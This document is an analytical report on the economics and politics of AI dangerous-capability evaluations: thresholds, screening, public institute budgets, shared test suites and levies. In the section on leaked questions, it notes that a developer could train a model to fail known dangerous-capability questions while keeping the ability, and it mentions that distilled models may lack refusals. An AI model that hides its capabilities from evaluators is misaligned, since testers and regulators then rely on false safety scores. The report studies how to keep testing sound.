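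The New York State Senate's original bill covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the computing for the distilled model cost more than $5 million. The amended law has no such clause. According to a comparison on JD Supra, SB 53 doesn't explicitly cover distilled models either.

Legislators could add the stronger model's computing to the distilled model's total, but this would cover far too many models. Any small company that trained a customer-service chatbot on a frontier model's answers would have to add 3 × 10²⁶ operations to the chatbot's total. New York's $5 million minimum was a reasonable compromise, although as computing became cheaper, more capable models would have fallen below it each year.

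A better rule would depend on what the developer knows about the original model. A company that distils its own model has usually tested the original and can check the smaller one with a cheap comparison. One that distils a competitor's model has no test results from a version without safeguards, and the distilled model may lack the original's refusals. This case is riskier, yet the company may have no duties under SB 53, because a company that has never trained a model above 10²⁶ operations isn't a frontier developer.

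### The jump in cost at $500 million

A $500 million revenue threshold would remove the heaviest relative burden among the three hypothetical developers, which have yearly revenue of $30 billion, $3 billion and $300 million. If a law required the $10 million evaluation programme only above that threshold, the smallest developer would spend nothing instead of 3.3% of its revenue. The heaviest burden would then fall on a developer just over the threshold, at about 2% of revenue.

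This creates an incentive to stay small. If a developer keeps half of each extra dollar of sales, crossing the line pays only when:

revenue > line + cost of the duty ÷ share of sales kept

That gives $500 million + $10 million ÷ 0.5, or $520 million. A developer that expected to earn $510 million would do better to stop at $500 million, but one that expected $600 million would readily exceed the threshold. Successful AI companies can grow so fast that few would spend long in the range where stopping at $500 million is more profitable.

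Current American laws mainly require disclosure, so the range is tiny. Even with Rinehart's highest cost estimate for an earlier version of the RAISE Act, about $420,000, the range ends at $500.8 million. The jump would become a serious problem only if legislators required expensive tests at the same threshold.

The more serious flaw is that a model's danger doesn't depend on its developer's revenue. California's legislature wrote in SB 53 that it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but accepted that their models might pose catastrophic risks in the future. A developer with $300 million in revenue could afford a training run that costs $100 million. Although revenue is a good basis for deciding who should pay for a test, it is a poor way to decide whether the test should be done at all.

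### Tiers and phase-ins

Tiers reduce the jump by adding duties gradually. SB 53 already has two tiers, but the lower one involves no testing. A law could instead raise the developer's share of the cost steadily with revenue, from nothing at $500 million to all of it at $1 billion. A developer with $600 million in revenue would pay $2 million of the $10 million programme, and each extra dollar of revenue in that range would cost it two cents. The tests would happen only if someone else paid the remaining $8 million.

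Phase-ins give developers and evaluators time to prepare. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required outside audits only from 2030, so that the new AI auditing industry could grow to meet demand, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. The final law has no audit requirement. A long delay makes sense when there are too few auditors, because a requirement that developers can't meet would only hold up releases.

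A delay for each newly covered developer is harder to justify. SB 53 creates one by accident, because it bases a developer's duties on the previous year's revenue. A developer that earned $400 million in 2026 and $3 billion in 2027 would have only the lighter duties until the end of 2027. At AISI's estimated doubling time of 4.7 months, the length of hacking tasks that models can complete grows almost sixfold in a year, so a grace period could be reasonable for paperwork but shouldn't apply to dangerous-capability evaluations.

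### Screening tests

A capability threshold has a circularity problem, because someone must test a model to learn whether it needs testing. If that requires the full evaluation, the threshold saves nothing. A cheap screening test gets around most of the problem, since it only has to show whether a model might be dangerous. The average cost per model is then:

cost per model = s + q × E

Here s is the cost of the screen, q is the share of models it sends on to the full evaluation, and E is the cost of that evaluation. Suppose 40 new models a year are trained with between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations. Fully evaluating all of them at $500,000 each would cost $20 million. A $5,000 screen that sent on a quarter of them would cut the total to $5.2 million. If four of the 40 were dangerous, a screen that caught 90% of dangerous models would miss 0.4 a year on average, while a rule that tested only models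 above 10²⁶ operations would miss all four.

The screen should be cautious. By the earlier rule, a model should get the full evaluation if there is more than about a one-in-2,000 chance that testing it would prevent a catastrophe. Multiple-choice questions can't establish that the chance is lower than that for a model near the frontier, so most such models would still need the full evaluation. The savings would come from clearly weaker models.

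A regulator could screen models with a single capability score that combines many existing benchmarks. Epoch AI has built such a score and found that leading models improved by about 0.6 units a year, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The regulator could require a full evaluation of any model within 0.6 units of the leader, which would cover about the latest year of progress. Developers already run many of the benchmarks, so the extra cost would be small.

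However, that rule's threshold would rise as the frontier advanced, even though the same capabilities would remain dangerous. If today's best model could help someone build a weapon, a model that matched it in two years would be just as dangerous, even if it were far behind the new leader. The rule should therefore compare new models with a fixed model that evaluators have already judged safe, which is closer to the EU Code's approach. A general score could also miss a model with one narrow dangerous skill, so the screen needs separate questions on biology and hacking. Evaluators would have to replace those questions as models improved, which would add a modest fixed cost.

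The best arrangement is probably a low training-compute threshold, such as 10²⁵ operations, that triggers only the screen. Whether a model gets the full evaluation would then depend on its screen results and a few known risk factors, such as distillation from a competitor's model. Officials could still designate exceptions under published criteria, and revenue would affect only how much a developer pays.

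Developers would still have an incentive to run the screen badly, because a low score could save them $500,000 and weeks of delay. The screen would cost only $5,000 a model, so an outside body could run it instead. Screening all 40 models would cost $200,000 a year, less than half the price of one full evaluation.

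## Public evaluation institutes

A public evaluation institute could run such a screen, since it has no models to sell and doesn't depend on developers' fees. The existing institutes do far more than screening, and the largest costs several hundred times as much as a $200,000 screen. Whether taxpayers should pay for this work depends on who benefits from the tests.

### The case for tax funding

Economists call something a public good if one person can use it without leaving less for others, and if it is hard to exclude people who haven't paid. A published finding about a model's dangers comes close. If an institute learns that a model can break into company networks, every bank and hospital can prepare, however many of them read the report. A public good is worth buying if:

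b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ > E

Each b is the benefit to one of n people or organisations, and E is the cost of the evaluation. Suppose a $500,000 evaluation would save each of 1,000 organisations $5,000. The total benefit is $5 million, ten times the cost, but no single organisation would spend $500,000 to save $5,000. Each would prefer to wait for someone else to pay. The developer will pay for some testing because it wants to avoid lawsuits and bad publicity, but it has little reason to consider the savings to a hospital that isn't its customer. Taxes solve the problem by making everyone contribute.

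An institute can also spread fixed costs over many models. If five developers each spent $6 million building tests and measuring human performance, as in the earlier example, they would spend $30 million in total. An institute could do this work once for $6 million and use the results for all their models. Some duplication is worth keeping, since comparing separately built tests can reveal mistakes in them, but five complete sets are probably too many.

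A public institute can also test models whose makers would never pay for testing. CAISI published evaluations of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, in September 2025 and May 2026. Republican Senator Budd (2026) wrote in a letter to the White House that CAISI had found significant security vulnerabilities in DeepSeek's models, and that publishing the findings helped businesses avoid unsafe systems. DeepSeek had no reason to commission these evaluations, and an American evaluator funded by developers' fees would have had no client for them.

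An institute that tests foreign open-weight models has to supply its own computing, and it usually can't start until the developer has released the weights, when nobody can recall them. A government may also be tempted to make a rival country's models look dangerous, but that temptation is easier to control with open weights, because any competent team can download them and repeat the tests.

### Do taxpayers subsidise rich companies?

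An obvious objection to public funding is that developers can afford to pay, so it seems odd to ask taxpayers to help fund safety tests of their products. AISI's yearly budget is £66 million, or about $86 million at an assumed $1.30 to the pound. That is 0.13% of the $65 billion a year that Anthropic was earning by August.

One reply is that a free test, like one funded by donors, is a subsidy only if the developer would otherwise have bought it. Anthropic would not have paid for a test of DeepSeek's models, and it might not have paid for a cyber range as demanding as Zero Energy. Another reply is that governments already pay for safety tests in other industries. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, gives the example of American car safety, where a federal agency crashes cars into walls and publishes the results. Car makers are rich too, but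 buyers need ratings that the makers didn't pay for.

These replies work less well when an institute tests safeguards. If AISI finds a way around a model's safeguards and tells the developer before launch, the developer gets help it might otherwise have bought from a firm such as Irregular. OpenAI has asked American policymakers to give their own institute more money and support, as one would expect from a company that benefits from free work or wants credible tests. Tax funding is easiest to justify for capability tests with published results and for models whose makers won't cooperate. The case for charging the developer is much stronger when an institute helps privately with safeguards.

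### Budgets in Britain, America and elsewhere

The AI Security Institute says it receives £66 million per financial year, with long-term commitments. It also has priority access to public computing that cost over £1.5 billion, so its annual budget may understate its resources. But much of its money funds work other than testing models. It offers more than £15 million in research grants and studies topics such as how to control misaligned AI systems and how AI influences people.

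Congress gave CAISI up to $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year, according to the budget agreement as quoted by Federal Budget IQ. CAISI also had a $10 million loan, spread over the 2025 and 2026 fiscal years, from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for improving government technology. Counting half the loan, CAISI's 2026 total could reach about $15 million.

Journalists disagree about the gap between the two institutes because some count the loan and others don't. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published in mid-2026, counted it and put AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's (5.7 times at the exchange rate above). In November the Associated Press left it out and put the American budget at about one-eighth of the British one (a ratio of 8.6 at the same rate). The loan money was meant to last only until the 2026 fiscal year ended on 30 September, so both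 descriptions were reasonable when they appeared, but the larger gap is now the better guide.

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, calculated in 2026 that the United States would spend $850 million a year on evaluation if it spent the same share of its government budget as Britain does. This figure looks too high, because the same share would be about $350 million, assuming British public spending of £1.3 trillion and American federal spending of $7 trillion.

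The European AI Office relies partly on contractors. In 2025 the European Commission invited bids for about €9 million of technical help with AI safety, on subjects including chemical and biological risks, cyberattacks and loss of control. METR has a contract to advise the office on loss of control. The office may need less money than AISI for testing, because the AI Act makes developers evaluate their riskiest models, but its staff still need enough expertise to tell a good evaluation from a bad one. Singapore's national institute is a university research centre, the Digital Trust Centre. The government launched it in 2022 with S$50 million, which was meant to last several years and also fund other research.

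### What an adequate American centre would cost

The Institute for Progress has published the most detailed estimate of what a public evaluation institute needs. Its staff took the tasks the Trump administration had given CAISI, mainly in the July 2025 AI Action Plan, and sorted them into four workstreams. They estimated how many people each task would take after talking to members of leading evaluation organisations and looking at staffing at bodies such as AISI.

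They assumed a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington, and multiplied it by 1.8 to cover benefits and other employment costs. That gives about $350,000 per technical employee. The table shows their totals for an "equipped" centre that could do everything in the plan, and the number of people each would pay for.

| Workstream | Yearly cost | Staff at $350,000 each (inferred) |
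|---|---|---|
| Bringing AI expertise into government | $3.5 million | 10 |
| Developing evaluations and standards | $24.6 million | 70 |
| Monitoring AI progress and running evaluations | $13.7 million | 39 |
| Sharing findings, shaping international standards and working with industry | $10.2 million | 29 |

These come to $52 million. The think tank then added managers and support staff, 10% of salaries for other overheads, and two further items based on the cost of staff and overheads together, namely 10% for contracts and grants and 8% for computing. The whole calculation is roughly:

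yearly budget = staff × $350,000 × 1.10 × 1.18

An equipped centre would cost up to an estimated $84 million and support about 185 people (inferred). A "limited" centre would cost $26 million and support about 57. The limited centre could test new American and foreign models for the most serious risks, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, and write basic standards, but it would have little capacity to work with industry or other countries.

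The estimate uses the same $350,000 for everyone, which the Institute for Progress acknowledges overstates the cost of administrators and understates the cost of senior researchers. The institute also has an interest in a high estimate, since it signed a letter in April asking Congress for more money for CAISI. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) sent the letter with other organisations, including FAR.AI and the software company Workday.

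A more serious problem is that evaluations can become outdated much sooner than the think tank assumed. It wrote that, once built, they "can run for many years before needing major updates", and therefore expected engineers to move from building tests to running them. But models solved Zero Energy the first time AISI tried to use it, and AISI's main hacking suite stopped being informative for the best models within months. If the centre had planned to move 35 of its 70 test builders but had to keep them all building, it would need to hire 35 more people to run tests, which would cost about $16 million a year by the formula above. An equipped centre might therefore need closer to $100 million.

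### Is 8% enough for computing?

For the equipped centre, 8% comes to about $5.7 million a year, and for the limited one about $1.8 million (both inferred). The larger hacking suite described earlier has 1,000 attempts of 50 million tokens each. Running it once would cost $115,000 at about $2.30 per million tokens, the rate for AISI's runs with GPT-6.2 Astra. The equipped centre could afford about 50 runs of the suite a year and the limited one about 15. If monitoring added 20% to the cost, as at OpenAI, those numbers would fall to about 41 and 13. Either centre could still test every important release in a year, with some runs left over.

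The equipped centre's computing budget looks smaller when compared with the cost of other kinds of work. METR's six-day investigation at OpenAI used about $400,000 of credits, so 14 such investigations would use up the whole budget. The thieves who stole METR's key used about $29,000 of credits a day, which METR's staff mistook for normal use. A centre that used credits at that rate all year would need $10.6 million.

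Costs will also rise if tests keep up with the models. AISI's figures imply that the length of hacking tasks models can complete grows almost sixfold a year, and that token use grows at the same pace or somewhat more slowly. A suite at the limit of what models can do would then need 3.5 to 6 times as many tokens each year. If the price per token for the newest models stayed the same, the equipped centre could afford 50 runs this year but only 8 to 14 next year.

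A computing budget of 8% of the staff base is probably adequate for current tests but too low for a centre that wants to test long tasks in 2027. Raising it to 20% would add only about $8.5 million, for a total budget of about $93 million. Developers could also supply free credits, as they do for METR, although the centre would then depend on the companies it tests and would still have to pay to run open-weight models.

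The 10% for contracts, which is $7.1 million for the equipped centre and $2.2 million for the limited one, could be a tighter limit in biology. A laboratory trial large enough to detect a doubling of novices' success could cost $2 million in participants' wages alone. The limited centre could barely pay for one such trial and would then have nothing left for other outside experts.

### What the money buys

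The number of evaluations an institute runs is a poor measure of its value, since a week of automated questions and two months of expert red-teaming would each count as one. Findings that lead a developer to change something are better evidence. According to Transformer, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list multiple vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISI found.

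This is some evidence that Britain gets more for its larger budget, but it doesn't show that CAISI found nothing. Developers choose whom to credit, and CAISI may have passed its findings to officials or companies privately. Transformer's sources said the centre was still testing frontier models. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reported that CAISI signed agreements in May 2026 with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allow testing before and after release, and that its earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI continued in renegotiated form. CAISI had access to models from five major developers on a budget of about $15 million.

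CAISI lacked influence. It appears to have tested Anthropic's Fable 5 only days before the administration used export controls to take the model offline in June. Transformer concluded that the test had little effect on the decision, which presidential advisers and business leaders fought over. Like CAISI, AISI has no power to regulate, but it works closely with the National Cyber Security Centre, and its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI. Doubling CAISI's budget would not have given it such connections, which cost little.

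Both institutes need people whom developers also want to hire. AISI's leaders have worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and GCHQ, a British intelligence agency. CAISI was small but had some of the best technical staff in Washington, and Transformer named the centre's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, as an example. The Associated Press reported departures from the centre without saying how many, so the two institutes' staff retention is hard to compare. The Institute for Progress argues that an American centre must be able to pay team leaders more than the ordinary federal maximum, which special hiring rules already allow.

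CAISI's budget was roughly in line with its staffing. By the think tank's formula, $15 million supports about 33 people, and Transformer wrote that AISI had more than three times as many staff as CAISI. Turnover does more damage at a small institute, because a team of 33 that loses five specialists may lose its only expert on a subject.

### Political control of the American centre

The Biden administration set up the American centre in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, gave it a new mandate focused on national security and foreign AI, and it became CAISI. In 2026 it became CAISSI, and a bill in the House of Representatives would rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

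Its leaders have changed even faster. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became director. Transformer reported that this was partly because of hostility towards Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. Since then the centre's acting director has been the head of its parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), who holds both posts.

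In June 2026 the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its reports on models. Under Executive Order 14409, issued the same month, the Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA jointly develop classified cyber tests. Budd objected to the halt on 26 June. He supported the NSA's role but asked the White House to let CAISI publish as much as possible, because published results help other researchers and show how Chinese models compare with American ones. In August other members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped.

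The halt weakens the argument for tax funding. In the earlier example, 1,000 organisations each gained $5,000 from an evaluation because they could read it. If only officials can read it, they alone must benefit enough to justify the $500,000 cost. They may well do so when the subject is a cyberweapon, and some details should stay secret regardless. But if everything is secret, companies choosing a model learn nothing from tests they helped pay for, and outside researchers can't find mistakes in those tests.

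In October President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It would also include the vice president and the treasury secretary, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). About a week later, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (Reuters, 2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. A White House official attributed the plan to poor coordination with the Commerce Department and wanted the centre's leaders closer to where the administration makes decisions about AI.

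In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that political appointees could alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Both views are plausible, and the confusion over Fable 5 in June suggests that the centre needed better access to decision-makers. Nobody has shown that the White House changed a result, but the administration had already shown that it could stop publication, and informal reporting leaves few records for Congress or a court to examine.

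The House bill would give the centre a permanent legal basis and commission a study of whether it should leave NIST. The legal basis would make it harder for an administration to close the centre, but a director who wants to keep the job would still have reason to avoid embarrassing the president. A law would do more to protect the centre's findings if it required the centre to publish a summary of each evaluation by a deadline, with any secret details removed.

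### Funding for 2027

Congress funds an agency in two steps. An authorisation law permits a level of spending, and an appropriation provides the money. Reports about the centre's 2027 budget often confuse the two, so the proposals can look more generous than they are.

The president asked Congress for $27 million, with $11 million as a base and $16 million for faster testing of frontier models, evaluations of Chinese models and studies of AI progress. That is close to the cost of the limited centre. The administration prepared the request before Anthropic released Mythos Preview, so it didn't account for the jump in hacking ability that followed.

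The House Appropriations Committee (2026) offered up to $15 million, from which the centre would also have to fund a grant programme for AI chip security. The committee approved the bill in May by 32 votes to 28, according to its announcement. The $15 million is 50% more than the 2026 appropriation, but the increase would only replace the expiring loan, so the centre would have less for testing than in 2026 after paying for the chip grants.

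In June the House science committee voted unanimously for the bill that would put the centre into law. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that the bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Its sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, called this "insufficient" and offered an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it, admitting that nobody yet knew how much the centre needed. According to Transformer, House rules also stopped the bill from exceeding a ceiling set by the appropriations committee, which was then $20 million. Obernolte withdrew another amendment that would have lifted a cap on how many technical experts the centre could hire.

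The $100 million figure comes from a draft of the Great American AI Act, by Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, which would also have the centre license private verifiers. The draft stalled, largely because it would have overridden many state AI laws. In July, House members introduced its provisions on audits and transparency reports as a separate bill (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*).

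| Proposal | Yearly amount | Staff it could support (inferred) | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| President's request | $27 million | 59 | Requested appropriation |
| House Appropriations Committee | Up to $15 million | 33, or fewer after chip grants | Appropriation |
| House science committee | $20 million | 44 | Authorisation |
| Great American AI Act draft | $100 million | 220 | Authorisation |
| Institute for Progress, equipped centre | $84 million | 185 | Think tank's estimate |

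The 2027 fiscal year began on 1 October without an agreement. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) did not release its bill until 12 November. The committee's summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, lists $1.1 billion for NIST and no separate amount for the centre. The House bill has $1.3 billion for NIST, $547 million less than in 2026. The centre's final budget therefore seems most likely to fall between $10 million and $27 million, which would leave it at or below the limited version.

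The administration could add money without waiting for Congress. The Institute for Progress points out that NIST has wide discretion over its main research account, that the Commerce Department has a fund for one-off expenses, and that other agencies could pay the centre to run evaluations for them. But the House bill would cut the research account by $249 million, so any money it provided for AI testing would come from laboratories already losing funds. The think tank also supports the EPIC Act, which would create a foundation through which companies and philanthropists could support NIST's work. If AI developers became the foundation's main donors, the centre would have the same conflict of interest that tax funding was supposed to avoid.

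## Shared test suites

Even a small public institute could test more models if it didn't have to build every test suite itself. Any number of developers can use the same suite at once, which makes it partly a public good, like the published findings described earlier. But its owner can easily stop others from using it by not publishing the questions. If only a paying group can use a suite, economists call it a club good.

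### Why developers wait

Suppose a suite costs $5 million to build and is worth $6 million to each developer that uses it. A developer that builds the suite gains $1 million, while one that waits for another to build and publish it gains the full $6 million. This gives every developer a reason to wait, which economists call the free-rider problem.

A simple model from game theory gives a rough idea of how often they all wait. Let F be the cost of the suite, v its value to each developer, and n the number of developers. If they decide separately, each is indifferent between building and waiting when the chance that none of the others build is F/v. If all of them behave alike, then:

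chance that nobody builds = (F/v)^(n/(n − 1))

The chance that no developer builds the suite rises from 69% with two developers to 82% with ten, even though the ten together would gain $55 million from it. Real developers can negotiate, so the estimate is probably too high for a few large companies, and it fits many small ones better.

Something similar happened to Inspect Evals, a free collection of ready-made evaluations that AISI, CAISI and METR all used. In autumn 2025 its maintainers appealed for $50,000 to keep it going, less than a thousandth of AISI's yearly budget. AISI had funded the project from the start, but according to Arcadia Impact's *Inspect Evals*, the maintainers had asked it for enough to fund three full-time staff and received enough for 1.2. Users who didn't trust some of the tests were running their own quality checks, which duplicated work. Individual grant-makers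 covered the shortfall. One of them, Apollo's Marius Hobbhahn, gave $10,000 from a grant-making budget and wrote that a large funder should be supporting the project with hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars.

### What sharing saves

Suppose the $5 million suite also costs $200,000 per model to run, and each developer tests one model. A developer using the suite alone pays $5.2 million. If ten developers split the cost of the suite equally, each pays $700,000, and together they pay $7 million instead of the $52 million they would pay for separate suites. Sharing doesn't reduce the $200,000 running cost, so even with 100 developers, each would pay $250,000.

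Sharing helps small developers most. It cuts the cost for the hypothetical developer with $300 million in revenue from 1.7% of revenue to 0.2%, while the cost for the one with $30 billion was already under 0.02%. A large developer that tests five models a year can also spread the $5 million over all of them, so sharing cuts its bill by 75%, compared with 87% for a developer with one model.

The result depends heavily on the assumed $200,000. If elicitation, expert review and reporting cost $4 million per model, as in the earlier example of a $10 million programme, sharing the suite among ten developers would only halve the average cost, from $9 million to $4.5 million.

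### Leaked questions

A suite becomes less useful when its questions leak. Developers train models on enormous amounts of internet text, which may include published test questions and answers. A model with internet access can also look up the answers during the test, a risk raised in CAISI's draft evaluation guidance, according to ExecutiveGov. A developer can also use published questions to generate thousands of similar ones for practice.

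Leaked questions make a model look better than it is on an ordinary benchmark, but in a dangerous-capability evaluation they can cause errors in either direction. A model that has memorised the answers to virology questions may look more dangerous than it is, which wastes money on further tests. A developer could also make its model look safer than it is by training it to refuse or fail the known questions while leaving the underlying ability intact. Leaks can also distort comparisons between models. If an older model judged safe had seen the questions, its inflated score could make a more capable new model look safe by comparison.

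*What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's industry department (ISED), recommends keeping some test questions private. A model that does much better on the public questions than on the private ones has probably seen the public ones. But this check needs a lot of private questions. In the department's example, a model that answers 83 out of 100 private questions correctly could have a true success rate anywhere from 74% to 89%. If the same model scored 88% on the public questions, the gap would not be evidence of a leak. Halving that range would take about four times as many questions.

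The department concludes that only withholding a large share of the questions substantially reduces the risk, and says evaluators still disagree about how large that share should be. Some questions would have to stay private anyway, because detailed questions about weapons could help an attacker.

On cost alone, sharing usually wins despite the leaks. It lowers each developer's yearly cost of building tests if:

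number of users × useful life when shared > useful life when private

If a private test suite lasts 20 months, ten developers save money by sharing one that costs the same, as long as it lasts more than two months. A bigger danger than a short lifespan is that the shared suite leaks without anyone noticing and developers keep relying on its scores.

### From open to secret

Evaluators can avoid part of this problem by publishing their software and keeping their questions private. UK AISI released Inspect, its software for running evaluations, in May 2024. Inspect sends tasks to a model, scores the answers and keeps detailed records, and it remains just as useful if the model has read its code. AISI's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook* reports that Apollo Research dropped its own software after a three-month trial of Inspect, which had features that would have taken Apollo months to build.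 If those features would have taken one engineer six months, at an assumed $500,000 a year including overheads, Apollo saved about $250,000. METR built its own testing platform on top of Inspect.

British taxpayers paid for much of this work, and more than 240 people have contributed code to Inspect. Anyone can check open software and openly published test questions for mistakes, and new entrants can use both for free. But open projects still need paid maintainers. Generality Labs' Inspect Evals has grown to over 200 evaluations and now accepts code only from pre-approved contributors, although anyone can still report a fault.

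Sharing tests only among members of a group protects the questions better but can leave new entrants worse off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to its director's testimony to Congress (Meserole, 2026). In March 2025 they agreed to share information about weaknesses in their models, threats and dangerous capabilities. According to the Forum's *Progress Update*, they have since shared collections of jailbreaks and used the agreement to develop evaluation datasets on cyber and biological risks.

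To join the Forum, a company must have a track record of safety and the expertise and resources to develop or deploy frontier models at scale. Most start-ups would fail at least one of these conditions. If the six members split the cost of building the $5 million suite equally, each would pay about $0.8 million, while an entrant outside the group would have to spend the full $5 million to build its own. Only members could check the suite's quality. The Forum plans to try sharing information with non-members, starting with other frontier developers. This would help the entrants closest to the frontier.

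The Virology Capabilities Test is a better model for sharing. SecureBio wrote the test's 322 questions, many with original photographs, using money from a fund that AI companies and philanthropists set up. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) says the test is available to safety teams, regulators and academic researchers, so access depends on having a legitimate use for the questions rather than on company size.

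A trusted tester could also hold the questions and run them for everyone, as AISI plans to do with Zero Energy. In July, NIST (2026) began a programme that tests volunteers' models on hidden data in a sealed environment. Its first three tasks involve analysing images, so it doesn't yet provide dangerous-capability evaluations, but the same arrangement could work for them. Taxpayers usually pay, and a participant saves the whole cost of building the suite and perhaps some of the cost of running it.

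Outsiders can't see the questions, so they have to trust the tester, though a second institute could inspect the questions in confidence. Keeping the questions from the developer is harder, because most testers use models that run on the developer's computers, so the developer receives every question. A contract can forbid the developer from storing them. Running the model on the tester's own machines is safer, but a frontier developer may be unwilling to hand over a model worth billions of dollars.

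The strictest arrangement is the classified cyber benchmark that Executive Order 14409 requires. It can draw on secret information about real attackers, and its questions are unlikely to leak. Taxpayers pay, but the order provides no money, and its text in the Federal Register makes implementation "subject to the availability of appropriations."

Only officials with security clearance can check the benchmark. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside would catch a mistake. It proposes bringing in federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure facilities and don't depend on developers' money. This would be an improvement, though centres that rely on Defense Department contracts might hesitate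 to contradict the NSA, which is part of the department.

The benchmark saves an entrant very little, because the entrant would still need other tests. A developer can't use it to find problems during training, and Breaking Defense (2026) noted that the government may assess a model without telling its developer the result. The law firm Ropes & Gray adds that foreign developers may not want to submit models to an American intelligence agency.

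| Degree of sharing | Who pays | Who can check the suite | What an entrant saves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully open | Taxpayers, donors and volunteers | Anyone | The whole cost of building, though the questions may have leaked |
| Among members | Member companies, sometimes with donors | Members | Nothing, unless the group admits it |
| Held by a trusted tester | Usually taxpayers | The tester and anyone it lets in | The whole cost of building and perhaps some of the running cost |
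| Classified | Taxpayers | Officials with security clearance | Very little |

For most tests, the best arrangement is probably open software with private questions held by a trusted tester. Once models score too high on a set of questions for it to be useful, the tester could publish the set, leaving out anything hazardous. Outsiders could then check old results, and the tester would lose little because it would need new questions anyway.

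### What developers can't share

*Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is the first joint guidance from the public institutes. It says evaluators should score every model's answers the same way but may need different prompts and settings to elicit each model's capabilities.

The guidance suggests using 70% to 80% of a suite's tasks to tune prompts and settings, and reporting results only on the remaining 20% to 30%. The network calls these percentages a rule of thumb, and a very large suite could reserve a smaller share for tuning. In a suite of 40 tasks, the suggested split leaves 8 to 12 for reporting results. With ten tasks, a score of 50% is consistent with a true success rate from about 20% to 80%. Careful elicitation therefore requires larger suites, which strengthens the case for sharing the cost of building them.

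Some elicitation also depends on people and models inside the company. The Frontier Model Forum recommends that evaluators work closely with the teams that do a model's later training, and that developers keep helpful-only versions for testing. A competitor can't borrow those teams or models. A contract may also bar an outside tester that has learned how to get the most out of one developer's model from telling the next developer.

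Safeguards also differ between models. A filter that stops one model from answering cyber requests may have weaknesses that no other filter has, so testers have to attack each one separately. The jailbreaks that the members share help only with known attacks. Testers also have to arrange access with each developer, so running the same suite on ten developers' models could still require ten sets of negotiations over confidentiality, usage limits and what the tester may publish.

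### When institutes ran the same tests

The Forum has found that developers may run and score even a shared benchmark differently, which makes their published scores hard to compare. Public institutes have studied this problem in several joint exercises, including one in early 2025 on whether models follow safety rules in different languages.

In a later exercise in 2025, staff from AISI, the European AI Office and Australia tested the hacking skills of two open-weight models on Cybench and on Intercode, an easier public set of 79 tasks. They began with the same settings, including ten attempts per task and a limit of 2.5 million tokens, then changed one setting at a time.

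Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report in *International Joint Testing Exercise* that the choice of benchmark affected success more than anything else they varied. Changing the prompt or removing a single tool had no significant effect. The models responded differently to temperature, a setting that controls how random their answers are. These findings are reassuring about small differences between evaluators. But the institutes mostly divided the work instead of independently repeating the same test, so the exercise can't show how closely their results would have agreed.

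Single attempts were unreliable. On Intercode, one model solved 57% of the tasks in some attempts but failed them in others, and the other model did so on 49%. Uncertainty about the average success rate fell over the first five attempts but barely changed over the next five. Finding a rare success takes more attempts, as the earlier example of a model that succeeds 1% of the time showed.

A setting can also change the cost much more than the score. When the institutes removed the tool for running Python programs, the models usually found another way to run them, but token use on Intercode rose 13-fold for one model and 120-fold for the other. An institute that copied another's questions but not its tools could therefore spend far more to get a similar score.

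UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* also reports that the models ran into faults in the test environment on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed, so some of those failures may have been the testers' fault. Sharing a suite would spread such faults to every user, but it would also let more people find them. Doubling the token limit to 5 million hardly helped either model, though newer models made good use of much higher limits in AISI's later tests. A shared suite therefore needs its recommended settings updated along with its tasks.

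Grading was less consistent. In a separate part of the exercise, on fraud and leaks of private information, two AI models graded whether other models had behaved safely. They disagreed with human graders in about 23% and 28% of cases on average, and were usually more lenient. Evaluators who share an automated grader may all make the same mistake, so the suite's maintainers also have to keep paying humans to check a sample of its grades.

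The institutes' joint guidance so far covers only automated tests with ready-made questions. It leaves out uplift studies, expert assessments and attacks on safeguards, and gives only limited advice on AI agents. After meeting in Seoul in July 2026, the institutes planned to work on agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Shared standards are therefore developing first for tests that are already cheap to repeat. The institutes still have no shared protocol for laboratory trials, where one could save developers the most duplicated work.

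## Fees, levies and pooled funds

Even with a shared protocol, someone would have to pay for each laboratory trial. Developers can afford it, but a developer that hires an evaluator directly also chooses who evaluates it. There are three main ways to collect developers' money without giving them that choice.

### Fee, levy or pool

A fee per test is a charge for each model that a developer submits. A law or a regulator sets the amount, and the regulator assigns its own staff or an outside evaluator to test the model. If the developer refuses to pay, nobody tests the model, but that matters only if the developer needs the test, for example to release the model legally.

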